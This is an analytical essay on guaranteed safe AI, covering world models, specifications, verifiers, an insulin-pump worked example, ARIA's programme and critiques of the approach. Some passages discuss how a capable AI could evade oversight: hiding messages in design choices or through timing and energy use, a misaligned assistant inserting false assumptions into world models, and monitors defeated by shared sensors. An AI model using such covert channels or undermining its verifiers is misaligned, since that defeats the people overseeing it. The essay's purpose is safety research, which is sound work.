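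The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", and the argument for that claim starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from them. So if no proof exists that a system is safe, the system must be unsafe in some situation that fits its description. A sufficiently capable AGI might find that situation, and a malicious one would exploit it.

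This shows that a proof of safety exists for any safe computer whose description is complete, but not that anyone could write the proof down. A computer has finitely many states, so one possible proof is to check them all, but 300 bits of memory already have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without anybody having proved it, but they argue that people would then have to rely on other evidence, which an intelligent adversary could manipulate. That is a good reason to prefer proofs where they are available, but it doesn't show that proof is the only path.

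### How the joint paper came about

At the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and David Dalrymple (usually known as "davidad") realised how similar their research plans had become. They followed up with a series of workshops to work out what the plans had in common, as Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber describe in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The workshops led to the 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

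Dalrymple also credits Eric Drexler's "open agency model". Drexler had argued that people should give important tasks to "open agencies" rather than to a single opaque agent. In an open agency, separate parts set the requirements, solve the problem and check the solution.

The seventeen signatories include leading figures from both communities. Russell had warned for years about AI more capable than people, and Bengio had begun to do so in 2023, while Seshia, Barrett and Wing had spent their careers on verification. Joseph Halpern of Cornell had worked on a mathematical theory of causation, and Christian Szegedy, then at x.AI, had worked on translating informal mathematics into formal proofs. The acknowledgements thank Hatfield-Dodds, who later criticized the proposal, and Khlaaf.

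A verification researcher would recognise the structure. In 2016 Seshia and colleagues described checking a system *S* in an environment *E* against a property *Φ*. In GS AI, the world model takes the place of *E* and the safety specification takes the place of *Φ*. GS AI is more ambitious because *E* has to cover the system's effects on people, and the answer can be a probability as well as a yes or no. Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part design back to a problem-solving program of 1961.

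### The definition

Under Definition 3.1, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. There are three conditions:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee or something comparable.
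3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should err on the side of including too much.

The second condition is much looser than the name suggests. A proof that nothing can go wrong would satisfy it, but so would a proof that something goes wrong at most once in a million uses, or a risk estimate that approaches a correct bound with more computation, like the asymptotic result for the Bayesian oracle. Formal verification researchers would hesitate to call the last of these a guarantee, because at any point the estimate may be wrong by an unknown amount.

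An appendix restates the definition in symbols. A policy *π* gives the probability of each action the system might take, based on everything it has observed and done. The world model *m* takes the present state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification *ψ* assigns the policy and world model together a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm. The verifier *V* computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

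The world model returns a set of distributions because there are two kinds of uncertainty. If records show that the pump's glucose sensor fails once in 5,000 days, the engineers can put a probability on failure. They have no such probability for whether this wearer will go running tonight. Economists call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. A set can include one distribution for an evening with a run and another for an evening without, and the verifier has to show that the policy is acceptable under both.

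### World models, from level 0 to level 5

The limiter's specification covers the doses that leave the pump, but the wearer cares about what those doses do. Specifying their effects requires a description of the wearer's body. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such descriptions by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The last column of the table applies each level of the ranking to the pump.

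| Level | World model | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so all assumptions are hidden in the training data and the code | The glucose records used to train the network |
| 1 | A black-box simulator learned from data | A second network that predicts glucose |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, which people test against models from the scientific literature | A program that proposes equations for the wearer's metabolism |
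| 3 | Models of cause and effect, with probabilities, that human experts have fully audited | Equations that diabetes specialists have checked line by line |
| 4 | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics | Equations derived from the physics of the wearer's cells |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "At most four units in an hour", whatever the wearer's body does |

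Level 5 is the strongest but suits only a few properties. The limiter's rule comes close to that level, provided the hardware works. Nobody could prove in the same way that the wearer's glucose will stay above some level, because that depends on what the world is like.

Level 4 is far beyond present methods for anything as complicated as a person. Even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure. A single system can combine levels, using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing what they might do, without predicting which they will choose. The pump's world model could allow the wearer to skip any meal, and the verifier would have to show that every combination of skipped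 meals is safe.

Writing these world models by hand has worked for aircraft controllers, where engineers know the environment well. For harder cases, the paper proposes that language models write them as probabilistic programs, which include random events and which experts can read and criticise. The world model is separate from anything the AI system may have learned about the world, so the guarantee does not depend on anyone being able to interpret the AI.

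### Specifications, from level 0 to level 7

The specification scale starts at level 0, with no specification. At level 1, a group of people judge the system by intuition. At level 2, somebody writes the rules in ordinary language and a black-box AI interprets them. The limiter's cap belongs at level 3, where engineers write formal specifications by hand for a few easily expressed properties.

Level 4 works around the missing definition of a pedestrian. The top of the specification is a logical formula, such as "the car never touches a pedestrian", and a neural network decides what counts as a pedestrian. The formula is exact, but its meaning depends on a network that nobody can fully check. At level 5, AI systems write the specification in small parts and people audit all of them. Level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand, and level 7 would capture everything people might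 want in every situation.

A specification differs from the scores that developers usually train AI systems to maximise, because a system can satisfy it completely. If the pump earned a point for every minute at an ideal glucose level, it could always earn more, perhaps by taking risks. If it only has to keep the chance of a dangerous low under one in 10,000, lowering that chance further earns it nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore exclude specifications with no upper limit.

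Many specifications would need a definition of harm, and the paper includes one based on Halpern's work. Each outcome gets a value between 0 and 1, and the situation has a default value, which is what one would normally expect. An action causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose an ordinary evening is worth 0.9, the pump delivers two units, and the wearer passes out, which is worth 0.2. The dose caused harm because 0.2 is below the default of 0.9 and delivering nothing would have led to an evening worth 0.8.

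The result depends heavily on the default. If the engineers chose a default in which a person with type 1 diabetes receives no insulin, that default might be worth 0.1, and the same dose would no longer count as harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that putting it into a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Verifiers, from level 0 to level 10

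| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, from improvised ones to standard templates filled in at random |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, at level 5 with a view of the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much is still uncovered |
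| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above because real searches have to stop. If engineers spend a week searching for glucose patterns that make the pump's network propose an overdose and find none, a level 7 verifier assures them only that the search would eventually try every pattern. They can't tell whether it has covered 99% of them or 1%. With a level 8 verifier, they would know how many remain, say 2%, and could treat all the remaining patterns as possible failures.

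The limiter's four-step proof is at level 10, while seL4's proof is at level 9 because it is 200,000 lines long. According to the paper, level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since people only have to understand the proof checker.

The definition accepts asymptotic guarantees, but the scale places these at levels 6 and 7, below the threshold for a strong guarantee. Dalrymple's own funding programme later accepted level 7. Someone who hears that a product is "guaranteed safe" in this sense would still need to ask which level its makers have reached on each of the three scales.

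At level 9, the main obstacle used to be labour. The paper proposes to train an AI that only interacts with a theorem prover. One model would translate the mathematical and computer science literature into formal statements, a second would try to prove them, and both would learn from each success. The system would know little about the outside world and have no way to act on it, so its developers could let it become very good at proofs without much risk. Once people had a good specification and good proof tools, they could reuse them for each new AI system, whereas they have to repeat a thorough set of tests every time.

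### A guarantee for the pump

A much simplified world model can show how the three components fit together. Suppose each unit of insulin still acting in the body will lower the wearer's glucose by 30 to 50 mg/dL, and nobody knows which values in that range are more likely. Suppose also that all other factors that lower glucose, such as exercise, together have a one in 10,000 chance of lowering it by more than another 20 mg/dL before the insulin wears off.

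The specification requires that, for each dose, the probability of glucose falling below 70 before the insulin wears off is at most one in 10,000. Let *G* be the current glucose level, and *I* the amount of insulin that will be acting once the pump has delivered the new dose. In the worst case that the specification has to cover, glucose falls to

*G* − 50 × *I* − 20

This is at least 70 whenever

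*I* ≤ (*G* − 90) / 50

A gatekeeper can apply this rule to every dose the network proposes. If glucose is 150, the rule allows up to 1.2 units of active insulin, so a wearer who already has 0.8 units active can receive at most 0.4. At 90 or below, the gatekeeper blocks all insulin. The proof is one line long and holds for any network because it concerns only the doses that reach the wearer.

Unlike the limiter's proof, this guarantee covers the wearer's glucose. The limiter would allow four units for a wearer at 90. But the new guarantee depends on more assumptions. If the sensor reads 150 when the true level is 110, the gatekeeper allows 1.2 units, and glucose could fall to 30, low enough to make the wearer unconscious. The theorem would still be valid, because the world model assumes that the reading is accurate. The engineers could allow for a sensor error of up to 10 mg/dL by changing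 90 to 100 in the rule, but this would also reduce doses for everyone whose sensor is working.

### What happens when the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how doubt about the world model weakens a proof. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step. The chance that it is right at a given step is at least 1 − *e*, so the system satisfies its specification in the real world with probability at least

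(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* = 0.0001, the model of the wearer is right 99.99% of the time. The pump takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, so the guarantee holds over one day with probability at least 0.9999²⁸⁸, or about 0.97. Over thirty days, or 8,640 readings, that lower bound drops to about 0.42.

After thirty days, the proof supports only 42% confidence in the wearer's safety, and any further confidence has to come from other evidence. This does not mean the wearer has a 58% chance of harm within the month, because many errors in the model would be harmless and some would make the pump too cautious. To keep the confidence at 0.97 for the whole month, *e* would have to be thirty times smaller.

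The multiplication also assumes that the chance of an error stays below *e* whatever has happened so far, but flu could make the equations wrong for several days in a row. If *e* is only the overall chance of an error at each step, we can conclude only that the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − *n* × *e*. That lower bound is 0.97 for a day and 0.14 for thirty days.

The proof covers only what follows from the model, so the engineers also have to measure *e*, the rate at which the model is wrong, by comparing the model with the world. By the rule of three, supporting a value of 0.0001 with 95% confidence takes 30,000 independent steps without an error in the model. At one reading every five minutes, that is 104 days of readings, and readings that close together from the same person are far from independent.

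Dalrymple and colleagues suggest three ways to limit the damage. One is to authorise the system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. A shorter period makes the proof easier because it has to cover fewer possible futures. It does not improve the odds by itself, since thirty days at 0.97 still multiply to about 0.40. The benefit comes from correcting the model at each renewal. If the wearer does a finger-prick blood test every morning, the engineers' software can compare the result with the model's prediction and update the model before the next day starts.

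Runtime monitoring makes this comparison continuously. If the pump's model predicts a reading between 110 and 130 and the sensor shows 80, something in the model is wrong, and the pump should stop relying on proofs that assume the model is correct. If a monitor caught nine out of ten errors before they did damage, *e* would in effect fall to 0.00001, and the thirty-day figure would rise from 0.42 to 0.92. But a monitor that uses the same sensor as the network would miss the error if that sensor read too high, as the pump's alarm did in the safety case.

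GS AI systems should also have a trustworthy backup, because turning off the controller can be dangerous. A moving car could crash, and a person with type 1 diabetes becomes seriously ill without insulin. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. The pump's backup could sound an alarm and deliver a low, constant rate of insulin chosen by a doctor. This would control glucose less well than the network, but a doctor could judge its safety without the detailed model that has just failed.

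### Translating code and screening DNA

The paper's eight examples range from translating computer programs to stabilising the climate. Two of them show how much the difficulty depends on the world model.

In the first, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the two programs to do the same thing and the new one to be free of certain kinds of security hole. The world model only has to cover which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. It might include the assumption that two numbers are always small enough to add safely. This matters because C leaves the result undefined when the sum of two signed numbers is too large, while Rust either stops or wraps around to a negative number. A programmer can read and check these assumptions. A proof would then give about as much assurance as the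 proofs for seL4 and CompCert, and nobody would need to trust the language model. The translation would also preserve any mistakes in the original.

The second example is a company that makes DNA to order. The specification is to reject any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxic substance, and to accept useful ones. An AI "bioengineering agent" would have to verify that the risk from each order is below a conservative limit. Its world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, which biologists are still working out. Because that theory is incomplete, a verifier could make no logical errors and still approve a dangerous sequence of a kind nobody had studied.

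Dalrymple and colleagues include synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the tasks that need no complex specification. The task is easier if the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences. The machine then only has to compare strings of letters, and engineers could prove today that it never makes anything on the list. But someone could order a new sequence with the same effect as a forbidden one. A guarantee that covered everything the company wants to prevent would be much less certain.

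### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

The largest attempt to build such a system came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme followed in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA wanted to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

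In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned to build the gatekeeper from three adapted versions of the most advanced AI models. The first would work with human experts to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with the safety requirements. The second would search for proofs that bound the probability of failure, and a formally verified proof checker would check them. The third would retrain a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify. Dalrymple meant to keep the neural network, which Tegmark and Omohundro had expected to replace with ordinary code.

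The programme had three parts, each aimed at a common reason for thinking that guarantees of this kind are hopeless.

- Nobody can specify formally what it means to be safe in the real world. The first part would develop a language and software that experts in, say, power grids or epidemics could use to build such specifications without being mathematicians.
- Even with a specification, verified AI would be too weak to compete. The second part would train a controller for an important system, in simulation, that had proved safety bounds and still performed better than uncertified ones.
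- Even if it could compete, nobody would use it. The third part would get an organisation to run such a system in practice.

Dalrymple wanted to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Candidates included balancing electricity grids, running clinical trials and managing supply chains. Such fields suit the method because engineers already have good mathematical models of many of them.

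The larger aim was to change what governments and companies think is possible. Dalrymple used a simple game-theoretic model in which rivals consider agreeing to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until the world has adequate defences against rogue AI. Keeping such an agreement makes sense only if it does not last too long or give up too much economic value. He thought keeping it would become rational if the work took under 15 years and verified systems captured more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. He estimated that most people in 2024 expected the work to take 30 years and verified systems to capture 3%. Proof certificates could also help rivals enforce the agreement, because each side could check the other's certificates without having to trust the other side. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the inspections that made several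 nuclear treaties possible.

These thresholds depend on the assumptions of a very simple model, and the programme did not run long enough in its original form to test them. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has since redirected the programme towards general tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity.

### The Singapore Consensus

By 2025 the approach was on an international research agenda. On 26 April, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Chinese universities and several governments' AI safety institutes. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists "Guaranteed safety by design" as one of six areas of research on how to build trustworthy systems. The entry covers world models with formal guarantees, turning what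 a network has learned into verified code, and building large systems from small verified parts.

The entry is weaker evidence of wide support than it may seem. Tegmark, Russell and Bengio were three of the eight members of the committee that drafted the document, and Tegmark also helped coordinate the writing, though participants had several chances to object. Song and colleagues describe formal verification as a 100% guarantee only "given specified assumptions", and say current methods cannot provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

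## Objections to guaranteed safe AI and the replies

The argument for guaranteed safe AI has five premises:

1. People can build an adequate mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI system affects.
2. They can specify the harms that matter.
3. A verifier can show that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification in that model.
4. The result is useful enough for companies and governments to adopt.
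5. It gives them assurance that testing cannot.

Andrew Dickson published an essay in August 2024 that lists five limits on what formal verification can do for AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds also criticized the approach in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper on guaranteed safe AI, and they offered him co-authorship, but he does not believe the paper's core claims. Nora Ammann, one of its co-authors, answered both critics in January 2025.

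Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that GS AI deserves serious investment even though it may fail and would not remove every risk from AI. A critic could therefore show that no system should be called "guaranteed safe" without showing that the research is a waste of money.

### Can the world model be good enough?

Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, so they cannot guarantee anything about the world. Fetzer made much the same argument about computer programs in 1988. Dickson's example is the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked with a verification tool called PropCheck. The tool explored every state of the design to show that it had no bugs for any permitted input. This check did not cover the physical landing or the effects of a transistor failure.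 About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, removing every software fault would only lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

The example shows what the engineers chose to prove, but not what they could have proved about a model of the landing. Dickson's comparison with self-driving cars is better evidence. Lives depend on these cars and companies have spent millions on them, yet none comes with a proof that it will not crash. If such a proof were easy to produce, some company would probably be selling a car with one.

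Biology is harder still. According to Dickson, the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, which had two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. When Google scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

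Ammann replied that a guarantee needs only a sound over-approximation, not this kind of precision. A sound over-approximation is a description that includes everything that could happen and possibly more. The statement "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, biologists could pair each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether that pair could let the virus in. If the virus had ten proteins and the cell surface had 3,000, that would be 30,000 checks, each on a tiny patch of membrane. The method would err on the side of safety, rejecting some useful gene therapies.

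This answers the claim that only a full simulation is enough. But somebody would still have to show that each pair of proteins cannot let the virus in, and Ammann admits that the full scheme is too hard at present. The scheme also covers only harm done by a virus, and Dickson had pointed out that a dangerous sequence could do damage without one if someone inserted it directly into the DNA of human cells.

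In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound over-approximations that are tight enough to be useful. The insulin pump shows why this is difficult. Its gatekeeper assumed that exercise and everything else apart from insulin would almost never lower the wearer's glucose by more than 20 mg/dL. Suppose new data show that a hard run can lower it by 80. A sound model has to allow for such a run after every dose, so the rule for active insulin becomes

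*I* ≤ (*G* − 150) / 50

The old rule allowed a wearer whose blood sugar is 150 to have 1.2 units of active insulin, and the new rule allows none. The proof still holds, but the wearer is left with high blood sugar, which also does harm. The engineers could ask wearers to warn the pump before they exercise, but the proof would then depend on nobody forgetting.

Steve Omohundro, replying to Hatfield-Dodds in the same discussion, argued that engineers do not have to model the world as they find it, because they can design systems that are easy to model. For example, chip makers follow design rules that give strong assurance that the chip will behave as intended. Ammann similarly limits GS AI to fields that scientists understand well and that do not depend on the choices of particular people. Within those limits, the first premise looks reasonable. But many of the harms that people fear most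 from AI involve the human body or mind, which nobody designed to be easy to model.

### Why monitor a system that has a guarantee?

Ammann's second line of defence is a runtime monitor with a backup controller. Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but sees no use for it if people really believe they have a guarantee.

There is no contradiction if the guarantee is conditional. Seshia and colleagues proposed the same combination of theorem and monitor for cars in 2016. Hatfield-Dodds's remark is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but it doesn't count against the design.

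Monitoring also helps with another of Dickson's objections, that any guarantee about the physical world will cover only short periods. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which has an advanced controller and a simpler, more conservative one. The verifier only has to show, a step or two ahead, that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than that the advanced controller is safe forever. The pump's rule already works this way. It checks whether the wearer would stay above 70 if the pump delivered nothing more after this dose. If every dose passes, a series of short guarantees protects the wearer for as long as the model is right.

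A monitor only helps if it notices the error in time and a safe fallback exists. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers modelled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, without any proof of how accurate this was. If the model is inaccurate, a monitor can switch to a backup controller and the robot loses a point, but a company that has already shipped a dangerous DNA sequence has no equivalent backup.

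### Can anyone specify the harms?

Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, objected that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require a perfect account of everything one is uncertain about. Ammann answered that a specification can list the states a system must never enter without having to capture safety in general, and that a separate requirement can cover how well the system does its job.

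No car can guarantee that nobody will ever crash into it. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* argues that a safe driver is one who does not cause harm, and points to an existing formal definition of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For example, suppose two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 metres a second. The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the rear car reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². The front car stops after at least 25 metres. The rear car travels 10 metres before braking and another 33.3 while braking, so it needs a gap of at least 18.3 metres. The rear car's designers can prove that it always keeps this gap, without predicting what the other driver will do, but the proof does not protect a passenger whose car is hit from the side.

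Specifying that a system will not damage anything else is harder. In a discussion of Dickson's essay, one commenter gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. Engineers can prove that the program does what they designed it to do, but to prove that it never triggers such a bug, they would need a description of every system it might contact, including its undiscovered faults.

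Human psychology may be the hardest case for GS AI. Ammann wrote that GS AI is meant for systems so capable that people could no longer safely deal with them directly, partly because they might exploit human psychology. Shah, who works at Google DeepMind and did part of a PhD on generating programs automatically from specifications, wrote in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies* that he strongly expected GS AI not to handle this problem, and asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of a human mind.

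Ammann's post contains a partial answer. A capable AI might hide a message in a harmless-looking solution, for example in how it arranges the parts of an engineering design. Ammann proposed to prevent this by requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. If the pump's specification asks for the largest dose that the rule allows, to the nearest tenth of a unit, only one dose qualifies. The network can supply it or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit. A weaker version would limit how many solutions qualify. With 1,024 acceptable designs, the choice among them could convey up to ten bits.

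Another commenter inferred from this that if people are safe from any manipulation shorter than *N* bits, they can use the system *N* times. But nobody knows what *N* is. A thousand bits are enough for a sentence of about 125 letters, and the commenter suspected that a thousand bits in a minute would be more dangerous than a thousand over a year. The AI could also leak information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. Confidentiality proofs for seL4 have the same weakness, because they leave out timing.

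The second premise therefore holds for many machines and for some of the ways an AI could harm people. The best proposal so far for preventing manipulation is to let the AI communicate almost nothing.

### Verifying outputs instead of weights

Hatfield-Dodds first objected that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for existing verification tools, and that a proof which treats the computer's arithmetic as exact would be irrelevant to the real model. In *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, he had earlier offered $1,000 to anyone who could solve what he considered a far easier problem. They had to take an image classifier that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy and find the largest possible change in the probability it assigns to some digit. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, replied that this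 attacked a straw man. Kosoy wanted theorems based on general assumptions about the world and about people, not theorems about a particular dataset.

Ammann largely agreed that the weights of large models are intractable to verify, but replied that GS AI does not need to verify them. Omohundro made the same point. An AI can do whatever computation it likes, as long as each solution comes with a proof that the gatekeeper can check. The objection about weights fails against GS AI as they describe it mainly for this reason, but it still applies to the part of ARIA's 2024 plan that involved retraining a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify.

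Finding the proofs has become much easier. Ammann reported that AI systems had raised their success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of mathematical problems, from 26% to 63% in a year. Less than two years later, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture related to ARC's, and the researchers could check it in Lean. Dickson had always accepted that AI would help with proofs, but objected that it would not help enough with models and specifications until it was already superhuman, which would be too late.

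Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write models as they already help programmers write code, for example by finding cases where a draft model gives a surprising answer. People would check the result to stop a misaligned assistant from slipping in a false assumption. This is plausible for a power grid, where engineers have the equations and the measurements. For the human body, much of the difficulty is that nobody has taken the measurements, and an AI cannot work them out by reasoning alone. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger for the first premise than for the third.

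### Undecidability and a new impossibility theorem

Some critics argue that verification of a very capable AI is impossible in principle. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) sets out an argument of this kind by Alfonseca and colleagues, which goes back to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. Applied to the pump, the argument has four steps:

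1. Suppose a checker could examine any program whatsoever and correctly decide whether it would ever deliver an overdose.
2. Take any program *Q* that has no access to the motor. Write a second program that runs *Q* and, if *Q* finishes, delivers ten units at once.
3. The second program delivers an overdose if *Q* finishes, and otherwise it does not.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved that no procedure can solve it for every program.

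CSER accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion that safe AI is impossible. Engineers need proofs only about particular programs, not a procedure that works for every program, and they can write those programs in a way that makes the proofs easier. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

A gatekeeper avoids the problem by rejecting any program without a valid proof. It would reject the program in step 2 unless somebody had proved that *Q* never finishes. It will therefore reject some safe programs, but it doesn't have to accept any dangerous ones.

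Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as part of its work, and CSER answered that engineers could build one that does not. That answer is less convincing now that AI agents routinely write and run new programs. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme is a better answer because it would let an AI write any program but would run only those that come with a proof.

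Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved a different impossibility theorem, which they first made public in 2025. They showed that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- Accuracy: it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- Trust: some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- Human-level reasoning: if a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

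The proof resembles Gödel's and Turing's. Let *A* be an AI system that judges whether programs always finish. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program *G*, which takes another program *P* and a record *T* of what *A* did when it examined *P*.

1. If *T* is not a genuine record of *A* examining *P*, *G* stops.
2. If *T* ends with anything other than "*P* always finishes", *G* stops.
3. Otherwise, *G* runs *P* on the pair (*P*, *T*) and returns a different answer from the one *P* gives.

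If *A* is accurate, *G* always finishes, because it runs *P* only after *A* has correctly judged that *P* always finishes. Anyone who trusts *A* can therefore conclude this, but *A* can never judge that *G* always finishes. If it did, there would be a record *T* of that judgement, and somebody could run *G* on the pair (*G*, *T*). By the third step, *G* would then have to return an answer different from its own, which is impossible.

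Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems, to other properties of programs and to systems that answer with well-calibrated probabilities. They also say that looser definitions of the three properties may be compatible. Under their strict definition, a system falls short of human-level reasoning if it misses a single problem, even one designed to defeat it. They don't claim that people can always outdo machines. The people who trust *A* are only as sure that *G* finishes as they are that *A* is accurate.

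For GS AI, the theorem means that an accurate and trusted gatekeeper will sometimes reject a program that its users could prove acceptable. This makes the gatekeeper slightly less useful, but the programs it accepts are no less safe. Neither impossibility result defeats the third premise.

### How much valuable work qualifies?

The fourth premise is more vulnerable. Ammann recommends GS AI for electricity grids, supply chains and some kinds of research and development, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. Shah asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people could use the AI only where they could prove that an answer was correct and unique. Nobody in the discussion gave an estimate. Setting the pump's dose would qualify, but writing a contract, planning a lesson or making a diagnosis usually would not.

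Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates point to well-understood, closed fields to argue that GS AI is feasible, but to the dangers of advanced general AI to argue that it is important. He admitted that different advocates often make the two claims. The objection is still serious because GS AI has to be both feasible and important for the same systems. A verified controller for a power grid, for example, does little to reduce the danger from a general-purpose agent that another company releases without a gatekeeper.

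Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that people would accept verified tools instead of general AI. He expected machine learning to remain better than explicit software at the tasks it does best. A tool that only answers questions is also easy to turn into an agent. Its owner only needs a short loop of code that asks the tool what a robot should do next and sends the answer to the robot.

Omohundro answered that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a learned system can find solutions as long as it accepts only formal problems and returns proofs. He agreed that tools are easy to turn into agents, but concluded that the world's software and machines must therefore be able to withstand harmful models. If small models that run on a phone may soon be capable of harm, he argued, no rule about how people use them will be enough.

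This would change the purpose of GS AI from making the most capable AI safe to protecting everything else. Ammann makes a similar case for cybersecurity, arguing that an AI that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas software with a proof could remove attackers' opportunities altogether. Ammann overstates the precedent by saying that HACMS showed how to eliminate all exploitable bugs, since full proofs covered only some components of its vehicles. But the general point is sound. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be great, and denied only that it was really an AI safety agenda. Other commenters disagreed, pointing out that a safe and powerful AI would be little use if a hostile government could steal it.

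Hatfield-Dodds called GS AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. A commenter thought this was unfair because the position paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that would test the approach. ARIA has since redirected its programme, and Dalrymple has changed his view. The more ambitious version of the fourth premise, in which verified systems compete with unrestricted AI, therefore remains untested.

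### Does a proof add anything to testing?

Even if the first four premises are true, a proof based on a world model is only as reliable as the observations that support the model. Hatfield-Dodds says "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would prefer researchers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not be a problem.

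Moving the problem can still be worthwhile. If one pattern of glucose readings in a billion makes the pump's network propose an overdose, tests will almost certainly miss it, but the gatekeeper's proof covers every pattern. The engineers must still test whether a unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dL, but this is much simpler than predicting what a network with millions of weights will do. They can also reuse the answer when they replace the network.

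Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that GS AI at least makes them explicit, so other people can check them. This is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody has written down. But a good safety case also makes its assumptions explicit, without anyone having to express them mathematically.

Omohundro makes the much stronger claim that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness. He blames the 1979 attack on verification by De Millo and colleagues for setting computer science back by decades. His argument about adversaries is a good reason to distrust tests, but it is also a reason to distrust world models, because an AI that can find every flaw in a program can look for flaws in the model's assumptions. For example, an attacker who cannot break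 the pump's limiter might heat the glucose sensor instead.

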